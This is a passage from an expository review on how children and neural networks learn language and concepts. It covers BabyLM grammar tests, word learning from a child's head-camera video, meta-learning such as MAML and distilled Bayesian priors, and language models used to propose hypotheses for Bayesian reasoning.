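| Yes/no questions | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| "The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself" | 58% (4 to 4½) | 89% (6 to 6½) | 53% | 62% | 73% |
| No questions like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 55% to 67% (3 to 4) | 78% to 93% (4 to 5) | 68% | 76% | 82% |

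The percentages are not strictly comparable, because children had to speak or act out sentences while networks only chose between two sentences. The trends are more informative. Children improve quickly on all three rules, whereas the networks improve slowly on two and not at all on the third, the rule for questions.

The researchers also removed every sentence that directly supports the right rule, which had made up about 0.2% of the text for questions and 0.07% for "herself". Networks trained on 10 million of the remaining words still scored above chance on all four cases. Yang and Bisazza's team conclude that networks can learn some of this grammar from indirect evidence, without innate syntax. For questions, their control weakens that conclusion. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous four scored 61% with the same text, and the network scored 56%. Since that program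 cannot represent phrases inside phrases, a score slightly above chance is poor evidence that a network represents them.

Much more text does help. A network of the same design trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored 79% on questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of item. The team also gave small networks extra biases, such as attention guided by sentence structure or an early preference for nearby words. These biases improved the networks' general grammar but had small, inconsistent effects on the rare cases.

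To test a learner's bias, researchers should give it examples that fit two rules and see which one it adopts. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues did this in 2023 with networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children. The networks practiced turning statements into questions, using sentences for which "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb" give the same result. They then had to form questions for which the two rules give different results. Bazin and colleagues report that one type of network followed the correct rule in 26% of cases and another in 15%. Both types had a bias from their experience or design, but it was mostly the wrong one.

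Bazin and colleagues cautiously conclude that such results show neither that children can learn grammar without language-specific biases nor that they need such biases. They are less convincing when they argue that networks must differ from children because speech to children often teaches networks no more than Wikipedia does. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) also reports no consistent benefit from such speech for grammar in English, French and German, but Yang and Bisazza's team found that childlike text did help in three of their four cases. The kind of text may matter for some rules and not others.

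### Learning words from a child's camera

A network trained on text alone gets words without the things they name. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired what people said with frames from the same moments.

One part of their model turns a frame into a list of numbers v, and another turns an utterance into a list u. The product v·u measures how well the two match. For each frame, the model computes the probability that utterance i, out of a batch of utterances, is the one that went with it:

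P(utterance i | frame) = e^(v·uᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(v·uⱼ/τ), where the sum runs over all utterances j in the batch

The constant τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the best match. Training adjusts the networks to raise the probability of the true pair, both from frames to utterances and from utterances to frames. A single frame can't show whether "ball" means the ball, the rug or the hand. But over many frames, "ball" occurs with balls more often than with rugs.

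To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it had to pick the picture that matched the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right about 62% of the time for 22 common categories from the child's own video, but only about 35% of the time for 64 categories shown in unfamiliar pictures. It had no built-in rule that names refer to whole objects or to shapes, so learners do not need such rules to link some common words with what they see.

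Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. Models trained separately on each child's video all learned links between words and objects, so the earlier result was not due to a lucky choice of child. Differences between the children's recordings mattered more than the choice of network.

The model still had help that children lack, because its words came from transcripts, already separated from the stream of sound. The tests covered words that families used often, so they give little evidence of how a child extends a new word after hearing it once. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks trained on such video, or on a child-sized amount of text, are not yet good at combining and manipulating symbols.

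### Is the comparison fair?

A newborn has a long evolutionary history, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. If evolution counts as training, children have had far more data than the word counts suggest, but very little of it can reach them directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding at most 2 bits, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify the strength of each connection. They can guide how the brain grows, and so produce general tendencies such as attention to faces or moving objects. Counting evolution as training therefore makes children look less efficient, but it also means accepting that some of their bias is innate.

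Children also influence their own data. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes research by the psychologist Chen Yu and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of parents and toddlers as they read picture books together. The toddlers' pointing reduced uncertainty about what a word meant more than their parents' pointing did. A network that learns from recordings is trained on the results of such choices but can't make its own. In a 2018 study, Sven Bambach, Yu and colleagues found that networks learned to recognize toys better from toddlers' head-camera footage than from their parents', partly because toddlers hold objects close and see them from many angles.

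Parents also respond to what children say. In the 2025 BabyLM round, researchers tried to imitate this by having a larger language model correct or score a small network's writing. The resulting networks were good, but they generally did no better than networks trained only on text. The larger model had learned from far more text than any child hears, so even a clear success would have been hard to interpret.

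Some differences between a child's experience and a network's training data matter less than they seem to. Blind children learn language, so a network's lack of vision cannot by itself explain its trouble with grammar. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane people of Bolivia, who rarely speak directly to young children. Such speech may help, but children don't seem to need much of it to learn language.

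### A test for learned biases

Researchers still influence what a network learns when they train it on a child-sized dataset. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, the result depends mainly on the network's architecture, learning procedure and starting weights, which need their own justification. BabyLM teams choose these partly because they score well, so a winning design may contain biases that researchers selected by trial and error, much as a Bayesian modeler might adjust a prior.

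Smith's training study suggests a better test. Researchers could fix a network's design in advance and train it on video and sound from several children's first 17 months. After this training, the network should not yet have a strong shape bias, because children that age don't. Teaching it four names for eight objects, where objects with the same name match in shape, should then produce the bias. The same training without the names or the matching shapes should not. The network should also narrow the meaning of a new word after three similar examples, as preschoolers did in the "fep" task.

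A network's success would show only that the data are sufficient for learning, as with the simulations of learned priors. Failure would be harder to interpret because the network might lack an innate bias, the chance to handle objects, or a good enough learning procedure.

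## Neural networks that acquire a bias by practising many tasks

A network that starts from random weights usually learns grammar more slowly than children do, perhaps because children have better biases. Researchers can give a network biases through meta-learning. Before the network is trained on the task of interest, it practises many related ones, each with a few examples to learn from and some new items to be tested on. It can then draw on those tasks when it learns a new one, much as the learner with the bags of marbles used earlier bags to interpret one marble from a new bag.

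Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a network that is given a small set of pictures, labeled by whether they belong to a category, and must then classify new ones. If shape determines the category in every practice task, the network should acquire a shape bias, as toddlers did in Linda Smith's training study. If the researchers reverse the answers on the test items so that color determines the category, the network should acquire a color bias instead.

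### Starting weights and fixed weights

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, searches for good starting weights. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample a task and make a temporary copy of the network.
2. Train the copy on the task's examples for a few steps, in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the trained copy's errors on the task's test items.
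4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would make slightly fewer errors after the same training.

Let θ stand for the starting weights. If the copy takes one training step of size α, MAML looks for the θ that minimizes

L(θ) = average over tasks of: loss on the test items at the weights θ − α × ∇(loss on the examples at θ)

The loss measures the size of the errors, and its gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting the gradient from the weights reduces the errors. The formula scores the weights after this training step, so MAML can produce starting weights that perform badly on every task at first but improve quickly.

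Another form of meta-learning uses the same weights for every task. Practice adjusts these weights, which then stay fixed. The network receives a new task's examples and question together as a single input, and it adapts to the task only through those examples. Large language models can learn from examples in much the same way.

### Why practice can lead to the Bayesian answer

Suppose a network practices a small version of the number game 30,000 times. Each time, a computer picks "multiples of 10", "multiples of 5" or "even numbers" with equal probability and draws one number from that set as an example, and the network has to predict whether the set contains 55. The example will be 60 in about 1,000 of the rounds with multiples of 10, 500 of the rounds with multiples of 5 and 200 of the rounds with even numbers. Only the multiples of 5 include 55, so the answer is yes in 500 of these 1,700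 rounds, or 29%. This is also the posterior predictive probability that the set contains 55, given the example 60.

If training penalizes the network by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, 29% is also the output with the lowest average loss. On these rounds, the average loss is 0.61 for an output of 29%, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 0.75 for 10%. The network can reach the Bayesian answer without anyone programming the three hypotheses or Bayes' rule into it.

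The general argument groups the practice rounds by the data d that the network saw. Among rounds with the same data, hypothesis h is the true one in a share P(h | d) of cases, which is its posterior probability. The next observation x therefore follows the posterior predictive, P(x | d) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h | d). Let q(x | d) be the probability that the network gives to x. Then

average log loss = Σ P(d) × (entropy of P(x | d) + D[P(x | d) ‖ q(x | d)]), where the sum runs over all possible data d

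The entropy does not depend on the network. The second term is the same measure of distance used in the formula for effortful updating. It is never negative, and is zero only when the network's probabilities equal the posterior predictive.

The network must be flexible enough to represent the posterior predictive, training must find the minimum of the loss, and there must be enough practice tasks. The loss must also reward accurate probabilities. If it counted only whether the network's top answer was right, training would not push the network to output 29% instead of 5%. New tasks must come from the same distribution as the practice tasks, since the argument doesn't cover data that the practice tasks never produce.

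Because the factor P(d) gives rare data little weight, a network can be close to the minimum overall and still be far from the Bayesian answer on unusual examples. Psychologists often choose such examples because they distinguish between theories. The result also concerns only predictions. A network that gives 55 a probability of 29% need not represent "multiples of 5" as a hypothesis internally.

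### MAML as a hierarchical Bayesian model

MAML restricts a network further, to predictions that a few training steps can produce. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows that MAML still has a Bayesian interpretation. The starting weights define a prior, and each task has its own weights, much as each bag of marbles has its own share of black. A full Bayesian calculation would average over all the weights a task might have, but MAML uses only the set it reaches after a few steps. Since a few steps cannot take the network far, these weights are a compromise between fitting the examples and staying near the starting point.

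For linear regression with squared error, stopping training after a given number of steps yields exactly the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centered on the starting weights. The width of this prior depends on the size and number of the steps. For other networks, Grant and colleagues show only that some implicit prior exists.

For example, a network could have a single weight, which is its estimate of the share of black marbles in a bag. The weight starts at 50%, and each training step on a black marble closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%. The last column of the table gives the value of a at which the marble model, after one black marble, would make the same prediction as the network. A low a means that in most bags, nearly all the marbles are the same color.

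| Training steps on one black marble | Predicted chance that the next is black | Equivalent a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.07 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.003 |

Suppose the network practices with MAML on a stack where a is 0.1, so that nearly every bag has one color. The best starting weight is 50%, because the bags are half black on average. It is also 50% for a stack where a is 10 and nearly every bag is mixed. With five training steps, the network predicts 70% for both stacks, whereas the hierarchical Bayesian learner predicts 92% for the first and 52% for the second. Whoever chose the number of steps therefore determined the strength of the network's prior.

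Larger networks are less limited, because their starting weights also affect how quickly each prediction changes. Grant and colleagues also suggest learning the step sizes from the tasks. But their result doesn't guarantee that the learned prior will match the distribution the tasks came from.

### A prior over languages

McCoy and Griffiths used MAML to transfer a chosen prior to a neural network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started from Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi's program-learning model, which had found the rule behind the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb. That model learns from few examples but is too slow to process millions of words of speech, whereas neural networks can process that much speech but usually need many examples to learn.

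McCoy and Griffiths first defined a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings, defined by combining operations such as joining symbols, choosing between them and repeating them. For example, every string in one language has an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B (ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on). Definitions with fewer operations have a higher prior probability. The researchers then sampled languages from this prior and used them as practice tasks for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol.

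After 25,000 practice episodes, the network learned the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used almost as efficiently as the Bayesian model, although none of them had appeared during practice. The same network without the practice needed about ten times as many strings to reach a given score. The Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, while the practised network took at most two and a half minutes.

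This speed allowed the researchers to train the network on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children, but practice made much less difference on this text. They measured how well the network predicted each word using perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The practiced network scored 19.67 and the unpracticed one 19.75, while a simple statistical model that uses only the previous four words scored 24.4. Practice sometimes helped more when there was less data, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text.

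Practice also slightly improved the network's scores on four sets of grammar questions. The clearest gains came from sentences with repeated structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without these sentences, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% on one of the sets. The prior contained an operation for repeating parts of a string, so practice helped mainly where English resembles the practice languages. The prior also contained a copying operation, and after practice, one exposure to a sentence did more to help the network predict a repeat of it. Expecting repeats is useful for a child, since 2.8% of the sentences in the recordings repeat the one before.

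*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the study, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English. The results on the full text support this criticism, since perplexity fell by only 0.4%, from 19.75 to 19.67. The evidence for rapid learning comes mostly from the artificial languages. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths have since applied the same method to concepts, in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024).

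### Simplicity or counting

McCoy and Griffiths used a prior that gave the highest probability to languages with short definitions, and they concluded that the network had acquired a preference for such languages. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) propose instead that practice may have built useful mechanisms into the starting weights, such as a counter, which later training could use. If so, the practice languages need not be simple, as long as they require the mechanism.

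To compare the two explanations, the researchers generated 5,000 languages with definition lengths spread evenly between 0 and 100 bits. Some networks practiced mainly on languages with short definitions and others mainly on languages with long ones. Other networks each practiced only one language from a set of nine. Three of the nine require almost no memory, such as the language a, aa, aaa and so on. The other six require a learner to keep track of earlier symbols, as in abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc, where the numbers of a's, b's and c's must match. They changed the symbols from episode to episode so that a network could not memorize them. In each episode, the network trained on strings up to length 10 and had to handle strings of length 11 to 20.

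After practice, every network learned each of the nine languages from the same small samples. Goodale and colleagues then checked whether each network gave high probability to the symbols that could legally come next. For example, only b can follow aab in the language ab, aabb, aaabbb.

| What the network practiced | Benefit for learning a new language |
|---|---|
| 5,000 languages, mainly simple | Large |
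| 5,000 languages, mainly complex | About the same |
| One language that requires tracking earlier symbols | As large or larger |
| One language that requires almost no memory | Small and inconsistent |
| The same tasks, but with a network that cannot count | None |

The network in the last row is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM. Earlier research had shown that LSTMs can count and GRUs cannot. Goodale and colleagues also found that practice on the demanding languages helped LSTMs learn even the undemanding ones. When given ten strings to learn from, these LSTMs did better on undemanding languages than LSTMs that had practiced on undemanding ones.

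The networks that practiced a single language are the strongest evidence against the idea that practice simply copies the distribution of tasks into the network. A learner with a prior of 100% for one language could never learn another, yet these networks learned several. Their success doesn't contradict the derivation of the posterior predictive, because the derivation covers only tasks from the practice distribution, and languages the networks never practiced have zero probability under that distribution.

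The comparison between simple and complex practice languages is less decisive. Complexity has no upper limit, and Goodale and colleagues acknowledge that their "complex" languages were of medium complexity. A preference for simplicity also matters most when the data fit both a short rule and a long one. A clearer test would train both groups of networks on a, aa and aaa, then compare the probabilities they give to aaaa. The short rule "any number of a's" allows this string, while a list of the three examples does not.

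The evidence for counters is also indirect. Goodale and colleagues did not look for counters inside the networks, and GRUs differ from LSTMs in other ways. They report that the LSTMs did not fully learn the language in which every string repeats a sequence exactly. This fits their explanation, because a counter can record how many symbols came before but not which ones. Goodale and colleagues did not test natural language.

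Architecture also mattered in McCoy and Griffiths's experiments, where distillation worked less well with a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, than with an LSTM. In 2025 other researchers meta-trained four common architectures on the same problems to see how far starting weights can make up for such differences. The differences shrank or disappeared, although all four architectures did poorly on problems very different from those they had practised. A bias that seems to belong to an architecture may therefore come partly from its usual random starting weights. The GRU's failure suggests a limit, because starting weights cannot supply a mechanism that the architecture cannot represent.

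In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues link the two factors. They train transformers on artificial languages before natural language, using ordinary training instead of meta-learning. They hypothesize that an artificial language helps if its symbols depend on one another as words do in natural language and the architecture can compute those dependencies.

### More training and longer strings

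In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) also deny that McCoy and Griffiths's network has the intended prior. When the network learns a new language, its training reduces errors on the strings and includes no term for the prior. McCoy and Griffiths stopped this training early, after 6 passes through a sample of 10 strings or 15 passes through a sample of 100. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network kept improving on the strings it was learning from but got worse on new ones, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

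The one-weight network has the same problem. Its prediction after a black marble rises from 70% to 99.7% if training continues from 5 steps to 50, as if the prior's influence were fading. A Bayesian learner's posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on how long the learner spends calculating. Grant and colleagues showed that stopping early can act as a prior, but nothing in this study linked the number of passes to the prior that McCoy and Griffiths had written.

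Well and colleagues also tested how far the network can count. After learning the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on from 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 a's, and stopped too early on longer strings. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's model finds a program that works for any number of a's.

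In this language, only about one string in five million has more than 38 a's, so the network's errors on such strings add almost nothing to the log loss. Adding a standard prior might not help much. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LSTMs failed to learn the same language's correct grammar even when training penalized large weights, which amounts to a prior that favors small ones.

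The same experiment also provides evidence that practice helped the network. After only ten strings, none with more than four a's, it counted correctly to 51. This fits Goodale's explanation better than the idea that the network reproduces a Bayesian model's posterior. It is unclear whether the limit is a fault in a model of people, who would probably lose count of 50 a's as well. Well and colleagues ran these tests on one randomly chosen network of the 40 McCoy and Griffiths released, but they do not expect the others to behave differently.

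### Instructions in an invented language

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they do not combine ideas systematically. A person who understands "skip" and "jump twice", for example, can also understand "skip twice". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether a network could learn to do this by practising many tasks, and then do it on new tasks with its weights fixed.

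They first tested 25 people with an invented language. Participants studied 14 instructions made of nonsense words, each shown with the row of colored circles it stood for. Some words stood for a color, while others changed or rearranged the colors around them, much as "twice" does. Participants then produced the circles for ten new instructions. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, they turned each word into one circle, as if every word named a color.

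Lake and Baroni's network was a standard transformer. Each practice task used new computer-generated rules for turning words into symbols, and the network had to answer a question from a few examples. Lake and Baroni report results for the most systematic of ten networks. On the human task, all of its top-ranked answers were correct. When they sampled answers in proportion to the probabilities the network assigned, 82.4% were correct, as were 77.8% of the longer answers.

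The network also made errors like people's, but the researchers had mixed such errors into its practice tasks about as often as people make them. The table compares how well different models predicted people's answers. A log-likelihood closer to zero means better predictions, and Lake and Baroni treat differences of less than 8 as ties.

| Model | Log-likelihood of people's answers |
|---|---|
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,265 |
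| Correct rules plus random slips | −539 |
| Meta-learned transformer, practice without human errors | −497 |
| Meta-learned transformer, practice with human errors | −358 |
| Correct rules plus human errors | −357 |

Meta-learning clearly helped the transformer, but the best network did no better than a model whose rules and typical errors the researchers had written by hand. For both the network and the handwritten model, the researchers had decided in advance which errors to include.

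In another experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen used one circle per word, kept the circles in the same order as the words, and gave every instruction a different answer. For this task, Lake and Baroni trained the network directly on some participants' answers, and it predicted the others' answers much better than hand-written rules did. Lake and Baroni present their approach as a model of what adults can do, rather than of how they came to do it.

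In tests designed for machine learning, a similar network made errors less than 1% of the time when it had to use new words or new combinations of words. These results did not cover new sentence structures.

### Trained networks or probabilistic programs

In 2024 Marcel Binz and colleagues argued that meta-learned networks could become a general tool for modeling cognition. A network can approximate the Bayesian answer even when an exact calculation would take too long. Researchers don't need to write down a prior or a likelihood, as long as they have a supply of tasks. They can also study limited minds by restricting the network, for instance by making it smaller, without adding a separate penalty for mental effort.

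Critics replied that this equivalence with Bayesian models is hard to verify when data are scarce, which is when the prior has the most influence, because it is difficult to tell which prior a network has. The network's predictions are easier to match with a Bayesian model's when data are abundant, but the prior no longer matters much then. Some critics preferred probabilistic programs, which combine structured knowledge with a general method of inference.

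A program that describes how bags get their marbles can predict the next color, estimate how mixed a particular bag is, and work out what to expect if someone adds ten white marbles. A network that has only practiced predicting the next color would need new practice tasks for each of the other two questions. People can often answer such questions without practice, which is a reason to keep programs as models of human reasoning even if a network predicts the next marble equally well. But programs can be very slow to run, as with the artificial language that took seven days.

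### Abilities once credited to symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument supported the view that the mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbol manipulation: combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing an unlimited variety of sentences, and learning rules from a few examples. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that occurred nowhere in its training text. They also cite Lake and Baroni's network as evidence for combining ideas and McCoy and Griffiths's network as evidence for learning rules quickly.

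They claim that people's ability to combine ideas and learn rules quickly is no longer good evidence for symbols at Marr's algorithmic level, but they do not conclude that networks think like people. A change in capitalization or tone can still alter a language model's behavior in ways that a systematic reasoner would avoid. At the computational level, symbolic systems may still be the best description of the problem that both people and networks solve.

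The networks in Griffiths and colleagues' examples all learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as natural language, computer code and artificial languages. Griffiths and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep symbols at the computational level, and ask whether a learner could acquire the same abilities without so much exposure to symbolic systems. They also leave open the possibility that the networks learned to implement symbolic rules internally, in which case their success would not be evidence against symbols at the algorithmic level. Researchers have found groups of network components that carry out rule-like steps, such as identifying who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". But small changes in the sentence's structure can disrupt these components, which would be surprising if they implemented a general rule.

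### Who writes the practice tasks

Meta-learning moves much of the hand-coding from the model to the tasks. McCoy and Griffiths chose the operations that define their languages and wrote the prior that favors short definitions. Lake and Baroni wrote the program that generates rules and specified the human-like errors. In both studies, the network acquired useful biases because the researchers already knew what they wanted it to learn. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only as a tool for giving a network a chosen bias, and do not claim that people acquire their biases this way. They suggest comparing theories by giving different candidate biases to different networks and training each network on what children hear.

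Goodale's results suggest that researchers may not need to supply a long list of carefully weighted tasks, since one suitable language gave as much benefit as 5,000. The researchers still had to know that a language of strings such as abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc would encourage counting.

The practice tasks could explain where human biases come from only if they came from human experience. Recordings of family life could provide some of them. Each new noun could be a task, with its first few uses as the examples and its later uses as the test. If a network with no built-in preference for shape acquired a shape bias from such tasks, the bias would come from how families use words and from the network's general design, rather than from a researcher building it into the tasks.

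It is harder to imagine children getting this kind of practice with grammar as a whole. McCoy and Griffiths's network trained on 25,000 episodes, each with its own sampled language, while most children learn one or two languages. But children encounter thousands of nouns, so a bias about nouns is a better candidate for learning through practice than a bias about which languages are possible.

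## Language models as the source of hypotheses and priors

Researchers don't have to invent practice tasks if they start with a language model already trained on human text. That text covers prime numbers, tired athletes, the running times of films and much else that Bayesian modelers used to write into their models by hand. Some researchers therefore use the language model to supply hypotheses and background knowledge, and use Bayesian inference to reason with them.

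### Hypotheses in plain English

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, rebuilt the model of the number game in this way. Tenenbaum had listed more than 5,000 hypotheses in advance. Ellis's model has no list. Its hypotheses are English sentences, and it considers only those that a language model proposes after receiving the examples. It works in four steps:

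1. Codex, an OpenAI language model for computer code, receives an adapted version of the instructions that human players read, followed by the examples. It then completes the sentence "The number is", for instance with "a power of 2". Repeating this gives up to 100 proposals, and the model drops duplicates.
2. Codex translates each sentence into a short program in the language Python, which checks every number from 1 to 100. This shows which numbers belong to the concept and how many there are.
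3. The model multiplies each sentence's prior by its likelihood.
4. To predict whether a new number belongs, it averages over the sentences, weighted by these products.

The likelihood is the size principle with an allowance for error. If C is a sentence and |C| the number of members it describes, then

P(number | C) = (1 − ε) / |C| + ε / 100 for a member of C, and ε / 100 for any other number

The small number ε is the chance that an example is a random number from 1 to 100, so one example that doesn't fit a sentence doesn't rule it out.

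Ellis tried two priors. The simpler one is the probability that a small language model gives to the sentence as a piece of text. The other is tuned to human judgments. A separate network turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), that summarizes its meaning, and the prior gives each of these numbers a weight:

P(C) ∝ e^(θ·φ(C))

Training adjusts the weights θ until the model's predictions match people's ratings. This extracts a prior from the ratings without asking people to state their hypotheses.

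Because the model drops duplicates, a sentence that Codex proposes 40 times counts no more than one it proposes once. Codex therefore determines which hypotheses the learner considers but not how plausible they are. In Perfors's terms, the proposals are the explicit hypothesis space. If each proposal has a 3% chance of being "a power of 2", that sentence will appear in 78% of batches of 50 and 95% of batches of 100. When it doesn't appear, the learner can't consider it, however well it fits the data.

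### Fits to numbers and logical rules

With the tuned prior and 50 to 100 proposals, the model fitted the average ratings of Tenenbaum's eight players very closely. Because the ratings were averaged, Ellis suggests that each person might need only a couple of dozen proposals, which is more psychologically plausible than weighing 5,000 hypotheses. The fit was much worse when the hypotheses were written in Python instead of English, or when Codex made its proposals without the examples. When GPT-4 was asked directly whether each number belonged, its answers were quite unlike people's.

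The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has about 400 adjustable parameters and the ratings cover only eight sets of examples. Ellis tested it on ratings left out of the fitting, but the fitting apparently included other ratings for the same sets. The untuned prior provides better evidence, because it fitted the players' ratings reasonably well without being adjusted to them.

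Ellis then turned to the "wudsy" experiment of Piantadosi and colleagues, in which people learned logical rules from labeled shapes. GPT-4 proposed 100 rules after each set of objects, and the model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers. This test was stricter than the previous one because the answers came from different people who had seen different examples of the same concepts. The model also reproduced some specific mistakes. When the rule was "the largest object, if it is also blue", both people and the model seemed to learn "the largest blue object". The model did badly in this experiment unless its prior was tuned.

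For comparison, Ellis used a conventional model that searches for rules built from 28 handwritten logical operations. Even after searching billions of candidates, it fitted people's answers slightly less well than Ellis's model. It also could not represent two new concepts, "objects with the most common color" and "objects with the least common color", because it lacked the necessary operations. Sixteen people, recruited mainly from Ellis's department, learned both concepts within three sets of objects. Ellis's model, with the prior fitted to the earlier experiment, needed two sets for the first concept and four for the second. The test is small, but it shows the advantage of not having to choose the operations in advance.

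### A new model for each story

Ellis's model still handles only one kind of question at a time. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that people can answer questions no modeler has prepared for, such as whether a basketball team will win without its star. They propose that people build a small mental model for each new situation, containing only what seems relevant, and then reason coherently within it. They implement this in a Model Synthesis Architecture, which uses the language model Llama 3.1 to write a probabilistic program for each story.

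The table follows one story, in which Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Parse the story | Two facts in code: Kay won match 1, and Kay pulled a muscle in match 1. The code refers to functions that don't exist yet |
| Retrieve background | English sentences, such as that injuries are rare and weaken an athlete in later matches |
| Draft a dependency graph | A list of what depends on what: pulling strength depends on basic strength, effort and earlier injuries |
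| Write the program | Definitions for every function, including a 5% chance of injury per match and a 30% loss of strength afterwards |
| Run inference | Many simulated tournaments, of which the program keeps only those that match the facts |

The program computes its answers from the tournaments that remain. If Kay is strong in most of them, the answer is that Kay is probably strong. The method is simple but wasteful, because only about one in 20 simulated tournaments will include the injury.

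Llama generated the 5% and 30% figures, which a researcher would once have had to choose. It also drafted eight versions of the background and scored them to pick the best. The researchers simulated ten participants per story, each using a single program.

They tested the approach on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story reported the results of a few matches and was followed by eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and who would win next. Participants gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were.

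| Experiment | What the story explained | Judges | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How strength and effort vary and how they combine | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | Only which factors matter | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail such as an injury or an energy drink | 20 | 9 |

The researchers got the new details for the third experiment by asking another 20 people to write a comment that would change their own prediction.

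In all three experiments, the program's average answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one random half of the participants agreed with the other half. That standard was not very demanding, because people's answers were noisy and agreement between halves varied widely. In the first two experiments, Wong and colleagues also compared people's answers with handwritten models of the three sports. Both kinds of program were generally closer to people than Llama was alone, whether Llama answered directly or reasoned in words first. The gap was largest in the third experiment and clearer for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, but in biathlon all the methods did about equally well.

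Part of the difference came from surprising results. Suppose Kay beats Avery three times and then loses once, and the stronger of two athletes wins 90% of their matches. If either is equally likely to be stronger at the start, the odds that it is Kay are

(0.9³ × 0.1) / (0.1³ × 0.9) = 81 to 1

One loss should therefore hardly matter. People mostly treated such upsets as flukes, but Llama sometimes reversed its estimate of who was stronger. The programs avoided this by weighing all the results together. However, their answers were spread more smoothly than people's and varied too little between simulated participants. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better on these questions, but also to write better programs. They had not yet compared their approach with such models or with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices.

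### What researchers still supply

Both models replace a handwritten hypothesis space, but their results still depend on the researcher's choices. Ellis chose the form of the likelihood, the rule for discounting old examples and a setting that makes the posterior sharper or flatter. Ellis also gave GPT-4 three sample concepts and asked it for rules "as simple and general as you can". Piantadosi and colleagues had expressed the same preference as a mathematical prior. Ellis expressed it partly as a request in English, whose effect is much harder to measure.

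Wong and colleagues wrote the prompts for every stage, including the instructions Llama follows to score its own drafts. They also chose WebPPL, a programming language designed for probabilistic models, so Llama did not discover the form of the programs.

Wong and colleagues contributed most to Llama's models through the worked examples they supplied. Before Llama wrote a model of canoe racing, it received four examples, including complete models of tug-of-war and biathlon. All three sports combine a lasting trait, strength, with something that varies from match to match. Llama could therefore have copied this combination, the most important part of the structure, from the examples instead of retrieving it from general knowledge. They report that the examples often influenced the programs too much, and that the system could rearrange the parts it had received but struggled to invent new ones.

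The third experiment, which was meant to be open-ended, had the same problem. The programs could not handle comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers added an example with functions for "before" and "after". They had also reduced 81 comments to nine, keeping only those about a single athlete and a single event or trait. The experiment shows that the system can add a new factor to a familiar kind of model, but is much weaker evidence that it can build an unfamiliar kind of model.

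### Reading priors out of a language model

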